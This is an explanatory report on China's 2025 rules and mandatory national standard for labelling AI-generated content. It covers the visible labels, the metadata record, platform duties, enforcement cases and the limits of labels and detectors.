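# China's mandatory labels for AI-generated content: the 2025 Measures and national standard

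## Why China made the rules and whom they bind

Since 1 September 2025, companies that offer AI tools to the public in China have had to label the text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes those tools produce. The platforms where people post this content, the app stores that carry the tools and the people who use them also have duties. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures) set out these duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures together with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (the standard), prescribes how to make the labels.

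Article 3 of the Measures (CAC, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, 2025) defines two kinds of label. An explicit label is a mark in the content or the interface, in words, sound or graphics, that users can plainly perceive. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a man who asked a popular AI app for travel suggestions and noticed a new disclaimer saying that the response was AI-generated and that he should check it. An implicit label is a mark that a provider places in the file's data and that users do not easily notice. When someone saves a picture from an AI image tool, for instance, the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the content) must record that AI made the picture, which provider supplied it, and the picture's reference number. The Measures also encourage, but do not require, digital watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content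 itself.

In August 2025, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted a video celebrating a "new Maybach". People sent congratulations, and old friends called to ask for loans. According to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), the car existed only in the AI-generated clip, and nothing on the screen showed this. Wang's actual vehicle was a van worth less than a tenth as much. Had Wang posted the clip a month later, after the rules took effect, it would have needed a label.

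A more damaging falsehood began on 10 March 2025, when a user surnamed Xu had an app's AI feature write a story about a top celebrity who had gambled away a fortune abroad, then posted it on several platforms. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that the story spread as news that a leading male star had lost between one and two billion yuan in Macau. Many users pointed to the singer Jay Chou, whose management company denied any connection the next day. On 14 March the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that it had traced the story to Xu, who received eight days of administrative detention. The CAC published the Measures the same day.

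Geopolitechs lists two other cases alongside the Macau rumour. After the January 2025 earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. During the 2024 National Day holiday, people posted videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic and swore at people. The videos drew more than 120 million views.

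### The official argument for labels

With the Measures the CAC released a question-and-answer text in which one of its officials explained the thinking. Labels, the official said, should settle which content AI has generated, who generated it and where it came from, and they should improve safety at reasonable cost. Put in order, the reasoning has four steps:

1. People can mistake generated content for real content. AI tools let anyone produce text, pictures, sound and video quickly and in bulk, and the CAC connected this ease with misuse of the technology and with the faster spread of false information.
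2. A mark made at the source can travel with the content. The company whose tool produces a file is in a position to record that fact before the file leaves its service. It must also make sure that downloaded, copied and exported files contain the explicit label.
3. Platforms can find the mark and show it. The CAC described the metadata label as a convenient way for them to recognise generated content, and as the basis on which they can carry out their own duty to alert the public.
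4. Viewers who have had a warning are harder to deceive. The label reminds them to tell false information from true.

The official acknowledged that hidden marks in running text and watermarks in multimedia files were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs, so the agencies left both optional. They preferred cheaper methods, such as symbols in text, rhythmic cues in audio and entries in metadata.

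The authorities care at least as much as viewers do about who generated something. In the announcement that accompanied the Measures, carried by zgm.cn, the CAC said labels had two technical functions, alerting people and supporting supervision and tracing. Article 12 accordingly has providers share labelling information and help fight related crimes. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law quoted by Geopolitechs, named the same two aims, curbing false and harmful information without disturbing users and allowing content to be traced later. Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, saw labelling rules around the world as moving from reviewing content after the fact to controlling it at the moment of generation.

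The CAC also presented labelling as good for the industry. Article 1 of the Measures lists the healthy development of AI as their first purpose, and the official expected labels to help AI spread in chat, content production and design while limiting harm from misuse.

### From the 2022 provisions to the final text

The duty to label predates the Measures and goes back to the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the provisions on deep synthesis. Deep synthesis is the term in Chinese law for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 16 requires providers to add technical marks that do not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label wherever a service could confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic and imitated voices,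 generated or swapped faces, immersive scenes, and other services that generate or significantly change content. Providers of services outside that list need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

The implicit label in the Measures builds on Article 16 of the 2022 text, and the explicit label on Article 17. The 2022 text did not specify where a mark should go or what it should contain. It also did not require the platform where a fake appeared to check for a mark, or the person posting it to declare anything.

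In response to generative chatbots, the CAC and six other agencies then issued a second set of rules, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. These interim measures added almost nothing on labelling. Article 12 only requires providers to label generated images, video and other content in accordance with the deep synthesis provisions. The same month, a national standards committee published a draft practice guide for generative AI services. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the draft proposed a continuous on-screen notice with a minimum size, and the public had three days to comment.

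On 14 September 2024 the CAC published drafts of both the Measures and the standard, and public comment on the draft Measures closed on 14 October. The drafts already contained much of what is now in force. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the draft included explicit and implicit labels, metadata checks by platforms, and an option for users to obtain unlabelled content while the provider kept logs for six months.

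The final text differs from the draft in several places:

- **Purpose.** China Daily reported that the draft aimed to protect national security and public interests. Article 1 of the final text keeps the public interest and does not mention national security.
- **Exemptions.** As CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* set out, the draft expressly exempted organisations that develop or use the technology internally or for research, without offering it to the public in China. The final Article 2 has no such clause and instead refers to the services that earlier rules cover. Since the 2023 interim measures contain much the same exemption, the practical change is probably small.
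- **App stores.** In Conventus Law's account, the draft had app stores verify that a service offered the required labelling functions. The final Article 7 has them ask whether an app generates content and, if it does, check the materials on its labels.
- **Violations.** The draft, as CMS read it, tied penalties to severe consequences, while the final Article 13 covers violations in general.
- **Timing.** The draft foresaw a start in 2024. The final text allowed a transition of about six months, because, the CAC official said, companies needed time to understand the rules and build the functions.

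### The four groups

The labelling duty falls first on generation services, the providers that offer the public AI tools for making or altering content. They must add an explicit label when their service falls under Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, so the risk of confusing the public still matters. The implicit label, an entry in the file's metadata, is required even where nobody is likely to take the content for real. Providers must also explain their labels in the user agreement, and submit material on labelling when they register an algorithm with the authorities or undergo a security assessment.

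Article 9 lets providers leave out the explicit label in one case: when a user asks for an unlabelled copy and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The CAC official said the option was meant to meet industry's practical needs, and added that the user must still declare and label the content before publishing it.

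Distribution platforms, such as short-video and social media apps, must check uploaded files for implicit labels and put a conspicuous notice beside content that is found to be, or appears to be, AI-generated. They must also give users a labelling function and remind them to use it. The Measures go furthest beyond the deep synthesis provisions here, because platforms must now check and label files made with other companies' tools.

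App stores have the smallest role. They screen apps when developers apply to list them. This extends their duty under Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions to check that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessments and registrations.

Article 10 requires users who publish generated content to declare it and apply the platform's label. Had the Measures been in force, this duty would have applied to both Wang, who boasted about a car, and Xu, who invented a scandal. The article also forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply others with tools or services for doing so. The 2022 provisions banned anyone from removing, altering or hiding a label by technical means. That ban was broader in that it did not mention malice, but narrower in that it did not cover forging labels or providing the tools.

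Some activities are exempt from these duties or subject to separate ones. The 2023 interim measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If the state has special labelling rules for an activity, those rules take precedence. In its explanation, the CAC cited the clause in the interim measures on news publishing, film and television production, and the arts.

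### Legal rank and the 2026 draft revision

Laws passed by China's national legislature rank above administrative regulations, which are issued by the State Council, the country's cabinet. Below these are departmental rules from ministries and agencies, followed by normative documents, in which agencies explain how to apply existing rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law-firm overview of Chinese AI regulation, describes the field as a set of departmental rules and normative documents under general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

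The Measures belong to the lowest of these layers. The deep synthesis provisions were a numbered order signed by the heads of three agencies, while the Measures were attached to a notice addressed to provincial offices. The CAC official called them a normative document that refines existing requirements. They set no penalties of their own, and Article 13 leaves the authorities to act under other laws, regulations and departmental rules.

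The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), appeared on 28 February 2025 and took effect on the same day as the Measures. Many Chinese national standards are only recommendations, but this one is mandatory, and Article 11 of the Measures requires providers to comply with mandatory national standards. The CAC official said that the Measures assign responsibilities and the standard prescribes the methods. A company that labels all its output can therefore still break the rules if it doesn't use the prescribed methods.

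A pending reform would give the duty a stronger legal basis. On 3 July 2026 the CAC opened a second public consultation on a revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, an administrative regulation in force since 2000. Despite the similar name, this regulation is separate from the 2025 Measures and much broader. MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) called the revision a sweeping rewrite of China's foundational internet rules. The draft has 94 articles, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), and includes a new section on "intelligent information services", meaning internet services that use AI.

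That section would require providers of generation services to label AI-generated content in line with laws, regulations, other state provisions and mandatory national standards. It would also repeat the ban on maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, as CCTV News reported in *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Companies would still have to consult the Measures and the standard to learn what a label must contain. The revision would raise the legal rank of the labelling duty, which agencies now impose through their own rules, by putting it in a State Council regulation. The consultation closed on 2 August 2026, and no adoption had been announced by early December.

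## How the labels work, from the AI tool to the platform

Suppose someone in China asks an AI image service for a picture 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high, then posts it on a short-video app. The Measures require the image service to put a notice on the picture and a record in its file. The app must then look for the record and show its own notice. The standard specifies the wording and size of the notices and the data format of the record. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes a full English translation, argues that such standards can matter more to compliance staff than legal provisions because they give concrete instructions.

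### The visible label

An explicit label in words needs two parts: "AI" or its Chinese equivalent 人工智能, and 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthetic") or both. "AI生成" is therefore enough. The other requirements in the standard vary by medium:

| Medium | Form | Position | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised mark with "AI" | Start, end or middle | Legible; no minimum size |
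| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long, short-short | Start, end or middle | Normal speaking speed; clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; end and middle optional | Height at least 5% of the shortest side; at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later points optional | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
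| Chat windows and other interfaces | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Continuous display |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". For voice assistants and navigation, "start" and "end" refer to a single round of interaction, so one notice at the beginning of a long conversation does not seem to be enough. Article 4 of the Measures lets text and audio services use a prominent notice in the interface instead.

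The shortest side of the sample picture is 1080 pixels, so the characters must be at least 54 pixels high (5% of 1080). Chinese characters are about as wide as they are tall, so the eight-character label in the standard's sample image would be about 430 pixels long, two fifths of the picture's width. "AI生成" would be less than half as long. The August 2023 draft guide would have accepted text 20 pixels high, according to Akin Gump.

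A video of any length needs to show its label for only two seconds, although Article 4 also calls for a notice around the player. Since 1 September 2026, producers of AI-made micro-dramas, a popular format made up of very short episodes, have had to put a notice in a prominent place in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

Only services that could confuse or mislead the public must add the visible label. Appendix B of the standard repeats the kinds of service listed in Article 17 of the 2022 deep synthesis provisions and adds text-to-image tools, music generators, and tools that make video from text or pictures. Together, these cover most AI tools that consumers use to make media. But the list still begins with the condition about confusing the public, and the appendix is informative, meaning that it illustrates the standard without adding requirements. The Oxford China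 Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. The maker of an app that produces only cartoon stickers could argue that nobody will mistake them for something real, and neither the Measures nor the standard settles whether that argument would succeed.

### The record in the file

The implicit label has no such condition. A generation service must write it into the metadata of every file of generated content, in a field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. The record has seven entries:

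- `Label` holds the status: 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if a platform suspects that it is. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a guide for the company's customers, reserves 2 and 3 for platforms.
- `ContentProducer` holds the name or code of the generation service.
- `ProduceID` holds the unique number that the service gives the content.
- `ContentPropagator` holds the name or code of the distribution platform.
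- `PropagateID` holds the platform's own unique number for the content.
- `ReservedCode1` gives the generation service space for security data.
- `ReservedCode2` gives the platform the same.

No platform has handled the sample picture when the image service makes it, so the service also enters its own name and number in the two fields meant for the platform.

The coding rules, which came out with the Measures according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), build a company's code around its existing Unified Social Credit Code, an 18-character number for registered organisations. Companies therefore do not have to wait for an authority to issue them a code. The full code has 27 characters, as Alibaba Cloud explains. It starts with "00" for the version of the rules, "1" for an organisation or "2" for an individual, and "1" to show that a Unified Social Credit Code follows. After those 18 characters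 come "1" for a generation service or "2" for a platform, and four digits for the particular service or model. Anyone who reads the record can trace the file to a registered company. The standard mainly limits entries to basic Latin letters, digits and symbols, which makes a code more practical than a company name in Chinese characters.

The record's location depends on the file type. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued six practice guides in late August 2025, days before the rules took effect, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). They cover metadata in text, image, audio and video files, metadata security, and detection. The image guide uses XMP, a common format for embedding descriptions in files. It specifies where the record goes in JPEG, PNG, GIF and other formats, and its annexes include sample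 Python code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

The reserved fields can hold data that reveals tampering. In the standard's example in Appendix F.4, the service signs the metadata using a hash algorithm, which turns any data into a short string that changes when the data changes. The service stores the resulting 40-character string in `ReservedCode1`. A platform that checks this signature can tell whether someone has edited the metadata.

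How much protection this gives depends on what the service hashes. Alibaba Cloud suggests a hash based on the provider's code and the content number. A hash of only those two entries would still match if someone copied the whole record into a different picture, including a genuine photograph. Anyone who changes the data can also recompute an ordinary hash, but forging a valid digital signature requires the signer's secret key. The August 2025 security guide addresses both problems. It combines digital signatures with hashes and content fingerprints that bind the record to the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*. But the standard permits companies to use the reserved fields this way without requiring it, and a signature doesn't help once someone has deleted the entire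 record.

A digital watermark is harder to separate from a picture than metadata is, because it lies in the pixels. Watermarks are still optional under Article 5 of the Measures, as are hidden marks in running text, because the CAC was concerned about difficulty and cost. Alibaba Cloud's watermarking tool embeds 32 bits by default and 64 at most, which is enough for a reference number but not for a 27-character company code. The settings that make its image watermarks more robust also reduce visual quality. Under Article 5, a watermark can supplement the metadata but cannot replace it, although the tool's guide describes invisible identifiers as "metadata tags or digital watermarks", which could suggest that either is enough.

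### How the platform decides

Article 6 of the Measures sets out what a distribution platform must do with an uploaded file. Its rules amount to a procedure:

1. The platform checks the metadata. If the record clearly marks the content as generated, the platform places a prominent notice beside the post to say that it is AI-generated. The status is 1.
2. If the platform finds no record but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. The status is 2.
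3. If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, the notice says that the platform suspects AI generation. The status is 3.
4. If the platform finds none of these, it adds no notice.

Covington (2025), another law firm, calls the three statuses confirmed, possible and suspected. In each of these cases the platform must also write the status, its own name or code and its own content number into the metadata. The sample picture could therefore have any of the following records. A screenshot stands here for any copy that has lost its metadata, and the numbers are invented:

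| | As made | Posted with its record | Screenshot, declared | Screenshot, undeclared but detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Label` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `ContentProducer` | Image service | Image service | Unknown to the platform | Unknown to the platform |
| `ProduceID` | A-001 | A-001 | Unknown to the platform | Unknown to the platform |
| `ContentPropagator` | Image service | Platform | Platform | Platform |
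| `PropagateID` | A-001 | P-501 | P-502 | P-503 |
| Notice beside the post | None yet | Is AI-generated | May be AI-generated | Suspected AI-generated |

The screenshot still has the 54-pixel notice in its corner unless someone has cropped it. A platform that detects the words "AI生成" there can only label the picture as suspected AI-generated content. If the user declares that they used AI, the platform can only say that the picture may be AI-generated. Only metadata allows it to say definitely that the picture is AI-generated. This is partly reasonable, because anyone can type those words onto a real photograph or make a false declaration. But a forger can also write an unsigned metadata record, and the platform would then have to present the false claim as fact.

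A further problem arises when files move between platforms, because the standard allows only one metadata record per file and the record has room for only one platform. If a user downloads the picture from one app and posts it on another, the second app's entry presumably replaces the first. The record would then identify the company that made the picture and the latest platform, but not any platforms in between. Statuses 2 and 3 are harder to handle. A file that arrives with "may be" in its metadata is not clearly identified as AI-made, so the rule for confirmed content does not fit. The other two rules apply only when the platform finds no implicit label, and here it has found one. The obvious solution is to carry over the old status, but Article 6 does not provide for it.

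Platforms must also remind users to declare AI content. Douyin, a short-video app, describes its process in its one-year statement on the Measures (2026). It uses signals such as metadata to recommend a declaration while a user prepares a post, and it shows pop-up reminders for some undeclared posts. It adds a visible notice when it finds a record of AI use or suspects it, and it adds or updates the implicit label on all AI content published on the app. In June 2026, short-video platforms made the AI tag a mandatory choice at posting, according to a commentary on the financial site cnfol.com.

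Platforms without their own detection tools can buy them. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* lists image and video checks that read the implicit label and estimate whether AI made the content. For text and audio, it lists only the estimate. OCPL points out that the standard sets no minimum accuracy for any of these detectors.

### App stores and users

App stores check an app's labelling materials under Article 7, but the article does not require them to test the app's output. A tool that people use through a website does not go through this check, although its provider must still add the labels.

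Article 10 requires users to declare and label generated content whether or not the platform would have detected it. This matters for people who run a freely available model on their own computer, because there may be no service provider involved until they post the result.

Article 10 bans malicious tampering with labels. It also bans improper labelling that harms other people's lawful rights, which could include tagging a competitor's genuine product video as AI-generated. The Measures do not define "maliciously". A messaging app that strips metadata to make files smaller deletes the implicit label without any apparent malice. It is less clear how the ban applies to a designer who crops the notice out of the sample picture to improve the composition, then posts the picture without a declaration. The designer has plainly breached the duty to declare, but may not have acted with malice.

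### Cases at the edge of the definitions

Article 3 covers content that AI generates or synthesises but does not specify how much of the content AI must have made. The metadata format also has no value for partly generated content.

Both the 2022 provisions and Appendix B list face swapping, so an AI tool that swaps a face in a real photograph must add a visible label wherever the result could mislead the public. A tool that only brightens the photograph hardly falls under the catch-all category of services that "significantly change" information. Removing a stranger from the background falls somewhere between these cases. The metadata duty is harder to apply because Article 5 has no test of significance. An edited photograph either counts as generated content and gets the same value, 1, as a picture made entirely by AI, or gets no record. The 2022 provisions define deep synthesis to include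 technology that alters content, which favours adding a record, but they do not specify how small an alteration can be. Alibaba Cloud sells an image check that looks for partial AI editing, but a platform that finds such editing can still only mark the whole picture as suspected.

An essay that a person writes and a chatbot polishes raises the same difficulty. Appendix B includes services that edit text in imitation of a person, so a chatbot provider cannot avoid labelling simply because the user wrote the first draft. The author's own duty is less clear. Article 10 applies to someone who publishes generated content, but the Measures do not distinguish correcting commas from rewriting every sentence, and most polished essays will fall between the two. On a literal reading, an author who accepts a complete rewrite should declare it, but one who accepts only a few corrections need not, because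 AI did not generate the essay.

The label can also be lost when a user copies text from a chatbot. A provider may display its notice in the chat window instead of inside the answer, so a user can copy the answer without the notice. Article 4 requires files produced by downloading, copying or exporting to contain the explicit label. This clearly covers a downloaded document, but a "copy" button usually places text on the clipboard without creating a file. The word "copying" suggests that the agencies wanted the label to stay with the text, but a provider could argue that the rule applies only to files.

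Metadata does not help with pasted text either. The draft guide for text covered file formats such as Word's OOXML and PDF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text*. A pasted paragraph has no file to hold the metadata. If the user declares the text when posting it, the platform will label it as possibly AI-generated. Without a declaration, the platform has to find traces of AI generation in the wording.

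Many apps also rely on another company's model. The standard counts an organisation as a generation service even if it offers its model to the public through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. The company that supplies the model and the company that runs the app could therefore both be required to label the content, but the file may contain only one metadata record with one producer. Neither the standard's definition nor the metadata format specifies which company to name as the producer.

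The rules are clearer about copies without a visible label. An advertising agency could ask the image service for the sample picture without the 54-pixel notice. Article 9 allows this if the agency takes on the duty to label and the service keeps its log of the recipient for at least six months. OCPL stresses that the exemption covers only the explicit label, so the file must still have its metadata, with `Label` set to 1. When the agency posts the picture, it must declare that it is AI-generated, and a platform that reads the intact metadata must say so in a notice beside the picture.

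The rules are harder to apply to a printed poster. Article 10 covers publishing through online platforms, and paper has no metadata. The CAC's question-and-answer text describes the duty more broadly, as covering content released to the public, but the Measures do not say whether that includes a billboard. The six-month retention period for logs creates another gap. If an unlabelled copy causes trouble in the seventh month, investigators may still be able to trace it to the image service through its `ProduceID`, but the service may have lawfully deleted the record of who received it.

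## Whether the labels are applied and survive

The CAC's argument for labels depends on AI companies adding them, on the labels staying in the file until someone posts it, and on platforms catching AI-generated content that arrives without them.

Large AI companies do add labels. In the first four months, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Yiyan and other major services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, Xinhua reported in February 2026. Leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million posts. Calculating a labelling rate from either number would require knowing how much AI content these companies produced or carried. Comparing the two numbers doesn't help much, because most chatbot output never appears on social media.

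Some services also have a commercial reason to omit the visible label. OCPL compared three products from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. Dramart, a tool for making short AI videos, offers unlabelled copies with an explanation of the legal requirements. Jimeng, an image and video generator, labels the output of free users and sells unlabelled output to subscribers. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0 omits the visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Jimeng's paid tier may be lawful under Article 9 of the Measures, but it turns an exception meant for users with particular needs into a standard feature.

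### Penalties and published cases

Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended text took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, experts told Xinhua that the penalties for labelling violations still needed to be clearer.

A large enforcement action came on 12 February 2026, more than five months after the rules took effect. The authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called it the first major action that the regulator had disclosed under the labelling rules. A day later the social media app Xiaohongshu, also known as Rednote, said it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts. Its users had complained about realistic clips made with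 Seedance 2.0, as Dou (2026) reported in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*.

On 28 April the CAC announced action against the makers of AI tools. Inspectors had found labelling failures in Jimeng and two other ByteDance products: Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the announcement gave no details of those penalties. It is also unclear whether Jimeng's paid tier was part of the problem. ByteDance has ample engineers and lawyers, so a lack of resources is unlikely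 to explain its failures eight months after the rules took effect.

On 15 September the CAC published the case of a much smaller company, a Sichuan firm that offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. According to *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), the firm had not added visible labels or the required metadata, and its exported files also lacked visible labels. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. The firm had also skipped a mandatory security assessment, so the case doesn't show that labelling failures alone would have led to the order.

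### The compulsory tags for short videos

In May 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to require a content tag before publishing any short video. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists the choices: fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, or "no label required", which viewers do not see. Platforms must also go back through older videos. By March, six of the largest platforms had already added or updated labels on about 600,000 videos and removed more than 37,000, as Yang (2026) reported in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*.

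Reporters from CCTV News, the state broadcaster, tried the new system on 12 platforms in early June. Ten required users to choose a tag before publishing a video. JD.com, a shopping platform, and Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing service, let the reporters post without one. The platforms completed the roll-out on 14 June, according to Zhang Xiaowen, a commentator for the state-run site China.com.cn.

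The broadcaster's test found that most platforms had the menu, but it did not measure whether people choose truthfully. Anyone posting an AI-made clip can select "no label required". An AI-made advertisement fits two of the categories, but the order requires the uploader to choose one. Choosing "marketing" meets that requirement, but Article 10 of the Measures still requires the uploader to declare that AI made the video.

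### What the official totals count

The CAC has published several large totals since then, but they are not specific to AI labels. In a notice of 10 July, it said that over about two months the main platforms had removed 241,000 short videos that broke the tagging rules, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added tags 1.275 million times. These figures cover all six tags. The notice describes cases of staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering meals with his child, quarrels between in-laws and invented roadside rescues, and does not mention AI in any of them.

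The September total is even larger and broader. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives 5.61 million items removed, more than 49,000 accounts penalised and over 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The CAC's list of cases includes AI parodies of classic novels and chatbots with sexual content. A correctly labelled video could have been removed for most of these reasons.

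A compliance rate would be the share of AI-made posts that have the right label. Removal counts can't measure this, since they rise both when people break the rules more often and when inspectors work harder. The 543,000 items removed in February are also few compared with uploads, equal to about 0.4% of the more than 130 million videos that OCPL says people in China upload each day. Most of those videos presumably needed no AI label, though, which weakens the comparison.

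Outside observers have checked the platforms only informally. In February 2026, ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described abundant unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media, including landscapes with a real hill under artificial clouds. OCPL's researcher still found many on Xiaohongshu and WeChat in early June. Neither used a random sample, so their reports show that unlabelled videos were easy to find but not how common they were.

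No independent group appears to have published a systematic audit of labelling on Chinese platforms, but one exists for Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts using keywords related to AI and to social risks, and experts examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The four platforms operate under different laws from Douyin and WeChat, so the figure can't be applied to them. The same method could be used on Chinese platforms to measure what share of AI-generated content is labelled, which the CAC's totals don't show.

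### How marks disappear

Metadata can be lost even when no one is trying to hide anything. A screenshot copies the visible picture but not the metadata. Converting a file to another format, or exporting it from an editing program, creates a new file that may not keep the old metadata. Social media platforms often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025).

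The 2026 audit of the four Western-market platforms used content from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that still had standard provenance signals. They also commonly removed the signals after upload, so anyone who downloaded a file and posted it elsewhere would be posting it without them. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, YouTube labelled roughly half of the output from Google, Meta and OpenAI models, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. Chinese law requires platforms to look for one common record, which should make labelling easier, but whether it does is unknown.

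Xinhua's reporters found label-removal services openly advertised on shopping and social media sites, at prices from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) for basic tools to thousands for custom work. Article 10 bans such services, and the CAC has pursued some of them. But OCPL found that some AI companies' own watermark-removal features could erase the companies' visible labels. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing centre told Xinhua that platforms differ in their standards and detection ability, so content that one platform flags may get past another.

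A forged record can also cause genuine content to be labeled as AI-generated. A person who wanted to discredit a genuine video of an accident could add an unsigned record to it, and the platform would have to label the video.

Signatures would make such forgery much harder but would do little about removal. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a missing record would arouse suspicion only if genuine photographs also had signed records. Every camera, editing program and platform would then have to preserve those records. The Chinese rules don't require this for content that people make without AI.

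A digital watermark is harder to lose than metadata, but it can still weaken. Susser and colleagues explain that a watermark needs room for variation in the content, and that pictures offer a great deal, stories less, and computer code less still. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Gets Flagged?* that detectors for a common kind of text watermark perform close to chance after the text is translated.

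Nemecek and colleagues also reviewed seven benchmarks for watermarks in text, images, audio and video. The main image benchmark, WAVES, tests watermarks against compression, cropping, rotation and other changes, but not against the processing that WeChat applies to shared files. A watermark may therefore survive better or worse on WeChat, where much of China's content circulates, than its WAVES results suggest.

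Some AI-generated content is never marked. People who run an open model privately can skip labelling. Foreign tools may add no mark, or may add a record in a format that Chinese platforms do not check. ChinaTalk found that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media, partly because Chinese models tend not to produce subversive jokes, and that the clips lacked metadata compatible with the Chinese system. Many smaller tools were worse at marking their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duties applied and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking.

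### Detecting content without a mark

When a file has no record and its author makes no declaration, the platform has to judge from the content. It can use human reviewers and a classifier, a model trained to tell AI-made material from human work. Classifier accuracy appears uneven in the figures that OCPL collected. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images scored 55% on real images that AI had partly edited. Detectors trained on images from one generator lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators, and compression made them worse. Chinese video apps ordinarily face these conditions, because new generators appear constantly and platforms compress nearly everything.

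Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most posts are human-made. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts without marks, 100,000 of them AI-made. The detector catches 90% of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90,000 posts correctly and 45,000 wrongly, so a third of its flags are mistakes. The table shows how this changes if AI-made posts are rarer, or if the detector catches only 55% of them. All the numbers are invented.

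| | First case | Fewer AI posts | Weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| AI-made posts flagged | 90,000 | 9,000 | 55,000 |
| AI-made posts missed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,500 | 45,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 85% | 45% |

A platform can require stronger evidence before flagging content, which reduces false alarms but misses more AI content. In the first case, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1% of human posts, instead of 5%, to bring wrong flags down to 1% of all flags. The cautious wording of the "suspected" notice makes a false alarm less harmful, but an artist may still find the suspicion damaging.

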